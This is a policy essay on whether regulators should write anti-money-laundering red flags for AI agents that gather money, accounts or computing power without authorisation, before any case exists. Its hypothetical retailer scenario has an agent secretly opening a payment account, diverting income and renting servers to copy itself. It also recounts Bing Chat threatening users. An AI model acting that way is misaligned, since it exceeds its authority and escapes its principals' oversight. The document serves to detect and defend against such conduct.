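# Financial Red Flags for Misaligned AI Before the First Prosecuted Case

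## How official red flags are written and why AI actors are missing from them

A financial red flag is an observable sign that a customer or transaction may be connected to crime. Banks, money-transfer firms and cryptocurrency exchanges use red flags to decide which accounts to examine more closely. Public authorities publish them in lists, usually one for each method of crime, based mostly on conduct that someone has already reported or investigated. This approach is a problem for conduct that no one has yet prosecuted, in this case an AI system gathering money, accounts or computing power without anyone's permission. Whether officials should publish red flags for such conduct before a first case surfaces depends partly on how they write red flags in general.

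### From a suspicious payment to a monitoring rule

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an independent intergovernmental body that develops policies against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of the spread of weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025). Its Recommendations are the global standard, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. FATF also assesses countries, but it does not investigate or take part in individual cases, so whatever it publishes about criminal methods has to come from others who have observed them.

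The raw material for official red flags comes from national financial intelligence units (FIUs), which receive and analyse reports of suspicious transactions. The FIU in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. When a bank suspects a transaction, it sends FinCEN a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR). American institutions file SARs under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), the country's main law against money laundering, and officials call the accumulated filings "BSA data".

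A typology is an official description of how a method of financial crime works, drawn from many similar cases. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), the largest of the regional bodies modelled on FATF, publishes a collection of typologies every year. In the latest, APG (2025) applies the term to arrangements that people conduct "in a similar manner or using the same methods". Red-flag indicators are the parts of a method that a bank can see. Each is one observable sign that should prompt a closer look but proves nothing alone.

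A published indicator starts with conduct that a bank employee or monitoring program notices, such as money that enters and leaves a retired teacher's account within minutes. The bank investigates and files a SAR if suspicion remains. Nobody has established a crime at this point. On 30 October 2026 FinCEN issued an alert about payments that foreign commercial agents direct through American money-transfer firms, citing more than $8 billion in potentially suspicious transfers. The Hans India's *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers* reports FinCEN's caution that SARs provide investigative leads and do not establish wrongdoing. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) also notes that the filings can include lawful activity.

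Analysts at the FIU then compare the reports. Each bank sees only its own customers, but the FIU can notice when forty banks have described the same trick. The FIU passes leads to the police, who may open an investigation, trace funds, search premises and arrest people. Some investigations end in prosecution.

The anonymised cases come from these files. Each year APG's members and observer organisations send in case studies, notes on trends, research and information on enforcement. The published versions omit the names of suspects, companies and other jurisdictions, using labels such as "Person A" and "Jurisdiction X". The 2025 collection contains 114 case studies from 17 member jurisdictions and one observer. Of these, 67 involve some kind of fraud and 63 involve financial institutions. APG says members cannot share many other cases because the material is sensitive or because an investigation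 or trial is still running. Many of the published cases show successful seizures and recoveries, so the collection probably over-represents methods that authorities have already learned to catch.

The last step is to turn cases into indicators a bank can use. For a project on cyber scam hubs, compounds in which trafficked workers defraud people online, APG assembled 24 people from ten member jurisdictions, one observer jurisdiction and one observer organisation. They reviewed the literature, more than 160 questionnaire responses from public and private bodies, and interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency. APG's *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking Report* (2026) lists the resulting red-flag indicators in an appendix. Such lists can cover more than bank transfers. FATF's update on terrorist financing included patterns in travel and social media among its indicators, and in September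 2026 FATF shared signs of laundering through online gambling (Wack, 2026, *FATF shares signs that online gamblers are laundering money*).

In the last step, banks can turn the red flags into monitoring rules. According to FinCEN's web index, *Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets*, advisories often contain typologies and red flags, which institutions may use to improve their monitoring systems. For example, a compliance team might set its software to raise an alert whenever a week-old account sends most of a deposit to a cryptocurrency exchange within the hour. After FinCEN issued two publications on digital asset investment scams in September 2026, *FinCEN Scam Alerts Push Banks To Rethink AML Monitoring* (Lenahan-Pfahlert and Smith, 2026) presented them as a reason for banks to reconsider their anti-money-laundering (AML) systems. New rules produce new SARs, which go back to the analysts.

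### The deepfake alert of November 2024

One alert shows most of this chain. On 13 November 2024 FinCEN issued FIN-2024-Alert004 on fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic but inauthentic video, pictures, audio or text made with AI. FinCEN (2024) had seen an increase, beginning in 2023 and continuing in 2024, in SARs describing suspected deepfakes in schemes against financial institutions and their customers. Criminals had altered or generated the images on driver's licences and passports, and some had combined these images with stolen or invented personal data to create fictitious people. They had opened accounts under these identities and used them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds, including cheque, credit card, loan and unemployment fraud.

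FinCEN names three kinds of source for the alert: its own analysis of BSA data, open-source reporting, and information from law enforcement and partner agencies. The BSA data carried much of the detail. Banks had often found the forgeries when they went back over a customer's account-opening documents, or when an account had already aroused suspicion for some other reason. The nine red flags follow closely from what the banks came across:

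1. The customer's photo shows traces of alteration or does not fit other data, such as the date of birth.
2. The customer presents several identity documents that contradict one another.
3. The customer uses a third-party webcam plugin during a live verification check, or tries to change the means of communication because of supposed technical glitches.
4. The customer declines multifactor authentication, a login that requires more than a password.
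5. The identity photo matches an image in an online gallery of AI-generated faces.
6. Deepfake-detection software flags the customer's photo or video.
7. Detection software flags AI-generated text in the customer's profile or answers.
8. The customer's location or device data do not fit the identity documents.
9. A new or little-used account shows rapid transactions, high payments to risky payees such as gambling sites or digital asset exchanges, or many chargebacks and rejected payments.

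Eight of FinCEN's nine red flags for deepfake fraud concern who the customer is. The last concerns how money moves, and it would also fit many older frauds that involve no deepfakes. FinCEN acknowledges that no single red flag is necessarily a sign of illicit activity, and says institutions should consider the surrounding facts before judging a transaction suspicious.

In the alert, FinCEN also asks institutions to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any related SAR. Analysts can then use the term to find reports on this method and see whether it is spreading or changing.

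### Reports can be enough

Authorities usually draw on convictions, as in the anonymised cases, but they can describe a method before any verdict. FinCEN's deepfake alert refers to "suspected" use throughout its summary of the reports and cites no conviction. American law supports this approach. As the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in its note on the alert, *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024), Section 6206 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires FinCEN to publish threat patterns and trends from BSA filings at regular intervals.

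The first three cases in APG's 2025 collection had reached different legal stages. In one, Philippine authorities raided a company's compound, rescued around 900 workers and found safes holding 112.5 million pesos in cash (about $1.9 million), but APG still calls the compound a suspected scam hub. In another, a court convicted an Indonesian recruiter who had sent 19 people abroad for supposed cryptocurrency work. In Myanmar, police had arrested two suspects and were still investigating another. APG includes all three cases in the same chapter and does not rank them.

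Courts convict people and companies, and an AI system is neither. If an AI agent gathered money on its own, only a person or firm answerable for it could be tried, and the trial would focus on what that person or firm knew and neglected. If a typology required a conviction for the conduct itself, this conduct might never qualify. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) can be enough, however, so the gap is at the reporting stage, long before any trial. No publicly known SAR describes such an agent, though SARs are confidential and a bank may have filed one.

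Reports also lead to published red flags sooner than cases do. The rise in deepfake SARs began in 2023, and the alert came out in November 2024, less than two years later. The Indonesian recruiter sent her workers abroad during 2022, but her case did not appear in APG's collection until November 2025.

FATF's report on scam compounds is an example of case-based work at its most thorough. FATF's plenary, the meeting of its members, approved the report at its session of 28 to 30 October 2026. The report draws on more than 100 case studies, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. When the report was published a week later, The Tribune's *New landmark report from FATF calls for global action* put the count at almost 120 case studies and examples of good practice from more than 60 jurisdictions. According to FATF's *Publications* page,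 the report follows the money by examining how criminals generate, move, launder and reinvest the proceeds.

With that many cases, it is possible to measure how the scams work. In one case, analysts used blockchain records to trace more than $100 million from victims to digital wallets they attributed to a single compound. Scam money can leave a victim's account in as little as two minutes. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, cited Thai experience in which funds reached an exit point from the financial system within three to five minutes, while victims took an average of 20 hours to realise what had happened. Banks can use figures like these to set thresholds, and nobody could have worked them out before there were cases to study. Thomson also said that around 70 per cent of scam victims never report the crime, so even the best-documented typology of the year mainly describes the crimes that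 came to light.

### Grades of evidence

An authority might act on several kinds of evidence that fall between a hundred investigated cases and pure reasoning. They are ranked below by how far someone other than the author has checked that the conduct took place. The ranking is a judgement, not an official scale.

| Evidence | Who has checked it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | A court, after hearing the defence | How common the method is |
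| Investigation | Police or another authority, with powers to search and seize | Guilt, and sometimes the nature of the business |
| SAR | A bank, against its own records | Whether any crime took place |
| Developer's disclosure | Often only the developer | Completeness, and what a bank would have seen |
| Controlled test | The researchers, and anyone who repeats the test | Whether a system would act this way outside the test |
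| Written scenario | Readers, who can examine only the reasoning | Whether it ever happens |

The least secure step in this order is ranking a SAR above a developer's disclosure. A bank that files a SAR may know almost nothing about its customer, whereas an AI company can hold complete logs of what its system did and in what order. The argument for ranking the SAR higher is that the bank files it under a legal duty and has no product to defend. If a developer gives outside investigators access and they confirm its account, the disclosure moves up towards the second row. People disagree about whether any of the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 belongs that high.

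Strong proof that an event happened does not necessarily help a bank detect similar ones. An indicator has to describe something visible in an account, such as a payment, a login or a document. A conviction may rest on a confession and seized phones, which give a monitoring system little to use. A staged test in which an agent opens a payment account and moves funds could yield a precise record of what the bank would have seen. An authority that wants to warn banks therefore has to check both whether the conduct is real and whether a bank could recognise it, and the evidence on these two questions may come from different rows of the table.

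### Accumulation, misuse and error

Misaligned accumulation occurs when an AI system gathers money, accounts or computing power without authorisation from any developer, operator or user. The system would usually be an AI agent, which takes actions such as running code or making payments over many steps with little human direction. In a hypothetical case, a small retailer lets an agent manage its advertising. The agent opens a second payment account in the firm's name, diverts some of the takings into it and rents servers to run more copies of itself. Nobody at the retailer, the AI company or anywhere else asked it to do this.

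Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to commit a crime, where the system produces what that person asked for. The deepfake alert contains many real instances, such as a fraudster generating a passport photo, opening an account with it and laundering the proceeds of card fraud through the account.

An authorised agent can also make a mistake. For example, a company might permit its agent to buy cloud computing up to a monthly budget, and the agent might misread a price per minute as a price per hour and order sixty times what the budget allows. The company had authorised the kind of purchase, the purpose and the supplier, and the agent was trying to do its job but miscalculated the cost.

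The definition of misaligned accumulation depends on whether the agent had authority, regardless of its motive. If an agent disobeys instructions by renting extra servers to meet its user's deadline, it falls within the definition even though its final aim came from a person. Authority is much easier to establish than an AI system's aims, because investigators can use contracts, instructions and logs to determine what someone permitted. The limits of that authority can still be unclear when a user tells an agent to "make money" and asks no questions. The user has authorised something, but lawyers could argue about whether that covers opening a fifteenth account.

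### Why no list exists for AI actors

As of 4 December 2026, no official typology or list of indicators for accumulation by misaligned AI is publicly known. On 19 June 2026, FinCEN's index held only one alert with an AI technique in its title, and it was about deepfakes. The FinCEN publications that the press covered between September and early November dealt with digital asset investment scams, charities and foreign commercial agents, which are businesses abroad, not software. At the start of December, FATF's newest reports were on scam compounds and its evaluations of the United States and Canada. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has opened a consultation on changes to its Financial Crime Guide that cover AI, according to a headline beside AMLP Forum's *FinCEN publishes review of fiscal year 2022-23*. These changes are only proposals, and because the guide is for financial firms, "AI"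 may well mean the firms' own tools. FinCEN also issues non-public advisories, so the public record is incomplete.

Official writing on financial crime treats AI as a tool. FinCEN's deepfake alert defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", and every scheme in the alert has a criminal behind it. The scam-compound report describes AI-enabled content and automation as ways for scam networks to reduce costs, and Thomson spoke of criminals "weaponising" the technology. Even FATF's forward-looking *Horizon Scan* on AI and deepfakes describes risks and trends, and does not offer a typology drawn from cases of AI systems acting for themselves.

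The way banks report suspicious accounts may add to the gap. A bank that found an account controlled by an unauthorised AI agent would most likely report it as a shell company, a stolen identity or a money mule (a person who passes on criminal funds for others), because those are the patterns on its lists. Compliance officers have no key term for flagging a suspicion that no human is behind an account, so an FIU analyst would have to connect such cases by reading the reports' narratives. This is an inference from how the deepfake alert works, and no FIU has confirmed it. If it is correct, the first cases could go unrecognised for some time because they were filed under other headings.

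Some people think authorities should wait to write red flags until there is reported or investigated conduct to describe. Others think authorities should write them now, based on reasoned scenarios and tests, because the first serious case may cause harm before any bank thinks to report it. A third view is that authorities should issue provisional red flags, labeled as based on incomplete evidence, with a fixed date for review or withdrawal.

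## The case for waiting until there is evidence

On the first view, authorities should publish no red flags for misaligned accumulation until someone has reported or investigated a real instance of it. The material for this view comes from two older disputes, one over what anti-money-laundering rules cost and achieve, the other over how much evidence AI policy needs. Neither was about AI agents that hold bank accounts, so most of the figures below concern financial crime in general. As an argument, the view runs as follows:

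1. A red-flag indicator is useful only if someone knows how well it separates the accounts a bank is looking for from ordinary ones.
2. Authorities can learn this only from real conduct.
3. An untested indicator still has costs, for banks and for lawful customers.
4. No real conduct of this kind is on record, so authorities should not issue an indicator yet.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that a cost people can estimate should outweigh a benefit nobody can estimate. Someone who accepts all three premises will still reject that assumption if they think the first serious incident could be very large.

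### What a bank has to know about a red flag

An indicator discriminates if it turns up more often in the accounts a bank is looking for than in others. If nine in ten accounts run by misaligned agents made payments at four in the morning, that would not help a bank find them if nine in ten online shops did the same because their billing is automatic. A bank needs to know how often the indicator appears in both groups. The conduct also needs to be reasonably common, because when it is very rare, even a good indicator mostly flags innocent customers.

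Hardly any official red flag has a known error rate. FinCEN's deepfake alert, for example, gives no rate for any of its signs. If authorities could publish only indicators with known rates, they would have to withdraw most of what they have published, and few people who favour waiting would want that.

Those who favor waiting can fall back on a weaker premise, that someone must at least have seen the sign and the conduct together. The deepfake alert meets this standard because it was based on banks' own reports, while a red flag for misaligned agents does not meet it yet. This premise is easier to defend, but a single well-documented incident might satisfy it.

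### Whether only real conduct can supply the answer

The second premise is about half right. A bank can already measure how often a sign appears among its ordinary customers by running a draft rule over past transactions. Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard (2025), in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance*, did something close to this when they built an automated compliance system with a Danish start-up. They scored 816,227 transactions from OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, using rules based on FATF guidance, known typologies and crime patterns specific to such markets. The rules produced 3,055,724 alerts, partly because one trade could trigger several and was counted for both buyer and seller. The share of trades that looked suspicious was 4.5 per cent in the game-related collections and 21 per cent on OpenSea as a whole.

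Those rules were designed to detect human crime, and the totals do not show how many alerts were correct. Even so, they suggest that an authority could calculate, before any bank has seen a case, how much work a draft indicator would create. Anyone who opposes an indicator because it would swamp banks with alerts can test that claim now.

The other rate, how often misaligned agents would show the sign, is much harder to get. Staged tests could give a first estimate, but an agent may behave differently in a test than with real money, and next year's agents may not move money the way this year's do. Tests can suggest candidate indicators, but it is reasonable to want confirmation outside the laboratory before telling thousands of banks to look for them.

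Real conduct alone does not teach banks much either. To learn whether a red flag works, a bank has to know what became of its reports, and often it cannot find out. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that even FinCEN received limited data from law enforcement on how it used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). In March 2025 IRS-CI, the tax agency's criminal investigation arm, announced a programme to give banks more of this feedback (IRS, 2026). Without such feedback, the first real cases might leave the indicators no better tested.

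Waiting also assumes that banks would correctly label a case of misaligned AI when they report it. If they file the first cases under other headings, FinCEN's database could already contain the evidence people are waiting for.

### What suspicious activity reports cost

The premise about costs has the most data behind it. American institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Axelsen and colleagues cite 2020 benchmarks in which an average report takes around two hours and a complex one up to 21. At two hours each, the 2025 reports took about 9.6 million hours, not counting the time banks spent on alerts that never led to a report.

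Estimates of the total cost are rougher. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a figure of $59 billion a year for American compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act. The figure comes from a 2023 study by LexisNexis, which sells compliance products and so has some interest in a high estimate. Axelsen and colleagues quote estimates that worldwide spending exceeded $200 billion in 2023. They also cite Nazzari and Reuter (2025), who found little evidence that this spending has made money laundering harder or more expensive.

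### How much of it law enforcement uses

FinCEN mostly reports the share of investigations that used filings, and does not give the share of SARs that investigators used. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7 per cent of the investigations that IRS-CI opened began with a BSA filing, and in 89.3 per cent of those the filing was a SAR. Many more investigations drew on filings later, and 88.6 per cent had at least one filing connected to the main subject. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to SARs or to currency transaction reports (CTRs), which institutions file for cash transactions above $10,000, ranged from 15.1 per cent in international terrorism to 47.6 per cent in organised drug crime. FinCEN does not say how many FBI cases began with a report.

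FinCEN's figures for five FBI programmes include about 20,100 SARs that mention the bureau's subjects, equal to roughly 0.4 per cent of the SARs filed that year. That percentage greatly understates how many reports are used, because hundreds of other agencies search the same data and an investigator can learn from a report on a person who never becomes a subject. Authorised users ran 63.9 million searches that year. In a survey of about 1,400 users, 86 per cent said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination, although FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

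Anthony reaches a harsher result, about 275 investigations from 28.7 million reports. He estimated the number of IRS-CI investigations at 2,631 because the 2025 total was not yet out. Taking 11.7 per cent of that gives about 308 investigations, of which some 275 began with a SAR. However, three quarters of the 28.7 million reports were CTRs, which banks file whether or not they suspect anything. The calculation also leaves out every investigation outside IRS-CI. Anthony's stronger point is that a filing's usefulness after an investigation has begun does not show that it was needed to detect the crime.

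Europol reported in 2017, using data that ended in 2014, that investigators followed up about 10 per cent of reports to European financial intelligence units. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, reported that law enforcement had followed up a median of 4 per cent of suspicious activity reports (SARs) at the banks it surveyed. Danish institutions filed more than 80,000 reports in 2023, and fewer than half received follow-up, according to Axelsen and colleagues. These sources define "follow-up" differently, so their figures do not form a trend. The US Government Accountability Office's often-quoted figure of 5.4 per cent is the share of currency transaction reports that law enforcement accessed through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023, so it cannot be used as an estimate for SARs.

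An indicator for misaligned agents would have to start investigations, not just help with them, because no police force would already be looking for such an agent. SARs have their weakest record at starting investigations. By IRS-CI's own count, a filing started fewer than one investigation in eight, although the agency's chief, Guy Ficco, calls BSA data "often the first signal that something isn't right".

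A report that nobody reads when it is filed can still become useful later, because it stays in the database. If an AI company disclosed in 2028 that one of its agents had opened accounts in 2026, investigators could search the old filings and trace the money. SARs already help most in this way. That is a reason for banks to describe odd accounts carefully, but they can do so without a published list of red flags.

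The totals also describe the whole system, so they do not show how much burden one more indicator would add. FinCEN published a dozen advisories, alerts, notices and trend analyses in fiscal year 2025. One more publication might produce a few hundred extra SARs or many thousands, depending on its wording. An indicator such as "The customer makes payments by software at all hours" would describe many ordinary businesses. An untested indicator does impose a burden, but that alone does not show that the burden of a narrow one would be too great.

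### How advice turns into an expectation

Red flags are not formally binding. But in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposal for new rules on banks' compliance programmes, FinCEN writes that its own reports and Treasury's may be especially relevant to an institution's business, "thereby warranting consideration" when the institution assesses its risks.

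A bank that has to consider a list of red flags will want to be able to show that it did. The compliance officer goes through the flags and records which ones apply, and an auditor later checks the record. Then a government examiner asks why the monitoring software has no rule for the sixth flag, and the bank finds it easier to add one than to defend leaving it out, even though the law hasn't changed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has criticised supervision for its "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

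Penalties also encourage banks to file SARs. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three institutions, including TD Bank. A bank can face serious penalties for failing to report, whereas American law protects it from civil liability to the customer when it does report. Banks therefore have good reason to file when in doubt, a practice known as defensive reporting. No dataset records banks' motives for filing, so the share of SARs that are defensive is unknown. Regulators take the problem seriously. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies answered common questions about SARs, partly so that institutions would stop spending effort on work that does not help investigators.

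A bank can also close the account. The industry calls it de-risking when banks drop a whole category of customers because judging each one is too much trouble. FinCEN warns that this can push people towards services outside the regulated system, where authorities find crime harder to detect. The approximately 170 practitioners who met in Vilnius in October 2026 took a similar view. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) presents the findings of that summit and links legal uncertainty to caution and de-risking. It reports participants' opinions, and GCFFC did not verify the figures they cited.

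With AI agents, the customers most at risk would be lawful firms that let software buy advertising, rent servers or pay suppliers, because they may look very much like the hypothetical target. A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a SAR, so such a firm might lose its account without learning what it needed to explain. This secrecy also makes it hard to count how often lawful customers of any kind lose accounts this way. Even without a count, those who favour waiting can still argue that closing an account does real damage to a small business, while the benefit of acting before there is evidence remains hypothetical.

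### FinCEN's proposal of April 2026

FinCEN is trying to reduce some of these costs. On 7 April 2026 it proposed to rewrite its requirements for the programmes of policies, testing and training that institutions maintain against money laundering and terrorist financing. An institution would have to direct more attention and resources towards higher-risk customers and activities "rather than toward lower-risk customers and activities", and could move staff accordingly without fear of criticism. *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), from the law firm blog Subject to Inquiry, notes that the principle is already in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, and that the proposal adds it to the programme rules and explicitly protects institutions from examiners' criticism.

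FinCEN's earlier proposal, in 2024, asked institutions to consider both higher and lower risks when focusing their resources. Commenters objected that examiners could still penalise a bank for cutting back on the lower ones. Under the 2026 version, examiners would not replace an institution's reasonable judgement with their own, but they would still check that its decisions followed from a reasonably designed risk assessment. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take serious action over how it ran the programme only for a "significant or systemic failure". Regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before certain actions, which FinCEN (2026) describes as a first.

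No final version of the rule is publicly known as of 4 December 2026. Comments closed on 9 June. On 10 September, American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026), a notice for a sponsored online seminar, still advertised advice on how to prepare "before a final rule is issued". According to a commentary on Mondaq (2026), the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, so banks would have until at least December 2027. On 17 November, FinCEN made a separate proposal on customer due diligence, the checks a bank makes on who its customers are and what they do. The FDIC (2026), the federal deposit insurer, welcomed that proposal for giving banks more flexibility to concentrate on the greatest threats.

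The programme proposal concerns financial crime in general, but applied to a threat with no recorded case, it would mostly favour waiting. FinCEN says a community bank could decide that some of the government's published priorities do not apply to it, and would then not have to spend anything on risks for which it has "no identified exposure". A small bank could truthfully say it has no identified exposure to misaligned agents. A larger bank would struggle to rate the risk as high without a typology or a single SAR to cite, and any money it spent on the risk would have to come from its work against fraud or drug trafficking, where there are many cases.

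Other parts of the proposal weigh against waiting. An institution would have to update its risk assessment promptly when it knows, or has reason to know, of a change that significantly alters its risks. FinCEN gives new types of customer as an example. A payment firm that began to offer accounts for AI agents to operate would have to consider what those agents might do, even if no one had published a red flag.

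The proposal would also weaken one of the arguments for waiting. If examiners stopped second-guessing reasonable decisions, a bank could read a speculative red flag, record that it had no such customers and do nothing more. Publishing the flag would then do less harm, but it might also do very little good, because one of the banks that ignored it could have the first case. Banks also might not trust the new arrangement. The Mondaq commentary points out that many of FinCEN's most important expectations are in the preamble, which explains the rule, and that it is less certain how much weight supervisors would give them. The limits on enforcement would cover only banks, although FinCEN asked whether to extend them to money services businesses, which include many cryptocurrency exchanges.

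### Evidence-based AI policy

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding and systematic analysis, rather than hype, should inform what governments do about AI. They write about AI policy as a whole and do not discuss banks or red flags. Applied to financial red flags, their argument supports caution about a list that rests only on imagined behaviour, because a government that warned banks about such behaviour would lend official authority to a guess.

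The article's other main claim is that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Governments can encourage companies to evaluate models before release and require them to disclose more about their safety practices. They can also monitor harm after release and give legal protection to outside researchers who test the systems. On this account, some new rules are needed before the evidence exists.

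A government could therefore gather evidence while it waits. It could, for example, require AI developers to report any incident in which an agent obtained an account, money or computing power without permission, along with whatever a bank or cloud provider could have seen at the time. That goes further than anything Bommasani and colleagues propose, but it follows from their reasoning. The requirement would put the burden on the companies that hold the logs, and no bank would have to close an account. The reports would also show warning signs occurring together with the misconduct, which is the evidence needed to support the weaker first premise.

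Developers would not report agents they had not noticed, or agents running on openly available models that nobody supervises. Casper and colleagues criticise appeals to evidence-based AI policy and worry that a high standard of proof becomes an excuse for delay. This worry applies most clearly to a government that neither publishes indicators nor collects incident reports, since it could wait for years without finding out whether there had been anything to report.

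## The case for writing indicators from scenarios now

Supporters argue that authorities should write indicators now because the first real case may be very large, or banks may never recognise it. They add that guidance takes a long time to reach the software banks use, and that an authority that insists on real cases before writing indicators will keep describing threats it already knows.

A first case could be unusually large, though nobody can say how large. Most frauds start with a few criminals and spread as others copy them, so authorities can learn while losses are still modest. A fault in a popular AI agent, however, could appear in thousands of firms in the same week because they all run the same software. No measured loss supports this argument, and people could make a similar one about many threats that never arrive.

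Cases of any size could go unrecognized. If banks file the first ones under familiar headings, the authority will keep waiting for reports that banks do not know how to write. A published list of indicators would help, as would a key term for banks to use when reporting accounts that no person seems to control.

Guidance is also slow. FinCEN took one to two years to issue its deepfake alert, and banks then had to turn each red flag into a rule, adjust the rule until staff could handle the alerts, and train them. If those steps took another year, a warning that began with the first SAR might take three years to have any effect. This delay is a reason not to wait, but it also weakens the case for writing indicators now, since one that describes the agents of 2026 could be out of date by the time banks use it.

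### From a story to something a bank can see

An analyst writes an indicator from a scenario by choosing a course of events and asking at each step what a bank would see. In the hypothetical case of the retailer whose advertising agent diverts some of the takings, the agent first applies for a second payment account in the firm's name, and the payment company sees the owner's details on an application sent from a rented server. Part of the firm's card income then goes to an account the owner has never logged in to. Finally the agent rents more servers, and the bank sees regular payments to a cloud provider from an account that pays no wages, rent or tax.

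A draft indicator might read: "A second account in an existing customer's name receives part of the firm's income, which is spent mainly on computing, and the account shows no sign of use by the owner." A bank could test this indicator on its past transactions.

However, the analyst chose every step in the scenario. The agent could have persuaded the owner to open the account, or asked buyers to pay in cryptocurrency, and the bank would have seen different signs. Analysts can make the list less arbitrary by writing several scenarios and looking for signs that recur in most of them, although all the scenarios may share a mistake about how such an agent would behave.

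### What a demand for cases leaves out

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the general case against waiting for proof in AI regulation, though it does not discuss banks. It calls evidence indispensable, but argues that a government with too high a standard of proof will systematically neglect certain risks because the evidence it receives is already biased.

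Bias arises partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft concentrated on fixing the problems and, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the incident. A company whose agent had opened an unauthorised account would have similar reasons to fix the fault quietly. Researchers also learn most about what is easy to measure. A bank keeps a forged passport photo on file, where an employee can examine it again, but an account with genuine documents and no person behind it leaves much less to examine.

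A long run without accidents can also mislead people. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The example supports writing indicators from scenarios less than it seems to, because those engineers set aside evidence of danger, while an authority writing red flags for misaligned agents would be acting without such evidence. The example is also selective, since many systems with clean records go on working safely and are not cited.

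The paper also compares calls for more evidence about AI with the campaigns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies ran to delay regulation. Its main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), an earlier statement of the position that Bommasani and colleagues took in *Science*. Five of its seventeen authors had industry ties that they did not disclose. They later added a note that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should know about such ties, but they do not make the argument wrong, any more than new red flags would be wrong because firms that sell fraud-detection software would profit from them.

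Some opponents quoted by Casper and colleagues raise objections that apply directly to banks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, say there are no past data with which to calibrate predictions about artificial general intelligence. There are also none for estimating how often agents will open accounts for themselves. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to understand AI's marginal risk first, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. A bank would have to ask whether its present rules would already catch an agent that opens its own account. If the agent moved money through the account within an hour of opening it, an ordinary fraud rule might raise an alert, and a new list of indicators would add only a better explanation of that alert. Scenario writers should check each draft indicator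 against existing rules. In reply to demands like Casado's, Casper and colleagues note that forecasts of marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" only partly supports writing red flags now. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a rule about nutrition labels is process. The paper accepts that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. It treats the same poor understanding as a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence at little cost. All fifteen of its proposals are process rules for governments and AI developers, including incident reports, monitoring after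 release and records of computing power, and none would require anything of banks.

A red flag for banks can resemble either a process rule or a ban, depending on how the bank responds. If the bank reviews the account and files a labelled report, the red flag produces information, much as a process rule does. If the bank closes the account, a lawful business loses the use of its agent, which is closer to the effect of a ban. The argument in *Pitfalls* therefore supports red flags only to the extent that authorities can keep banks from treating them as grounds for refusing service.

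The two camps disagree less on this point than they appear to. The 2024 article called for a high standard of evidence where policy is "highly committal". A list of red flags is less committal if an authority can easily withdraw it and examiners don't enforce it strictly in the meantime. Someone could therefore accept the high standard for licensing AI models and still think a list of red flags needs less evidence.

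The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Naming the dilemma does not settle when to act, because the drawbacks of acting early and of waiting differ for each measure. A bad red flag wastes compliance officers' time and leads some customers to lose their accounts, but it is easier to undo than a bad statute. The dilemma also assumes that waiting brings evidence, which is reasonable for harms that victims report but may not hold for accounts that banks misclassify.

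### What FATF has already imagined

Official bodies already publish scenarios. In 2025 FATF held a roundtable on AI and then issued a horizon scan, a survey of risks that may develop. The scan, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, covers deepfakes in its first half and other AI in its second. It defines AI agents as autonomous systems that can make decisions and act without human intervention, so the idea of an AI system that moves money by itself is not new to the people who write the standards.

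Under the heading "known-unknowns", FATF describes four potential risks:

- Scammers use generative AI to invent people and events that persuade victims to pay. FATF calls this one "ongoing", so it is hardly an unknown.
- Launderers train models on ordinary customers' transactions and produce payments that look statistically normal.
- Criminal organisations run fully automated laundering pipelines, in which agents find weak points and reroute money with minimal human oversight.
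- Criminals make use of general AI, a system with broad, human-like reasoning, to plan whole laundering schemes and adapt them as they run.

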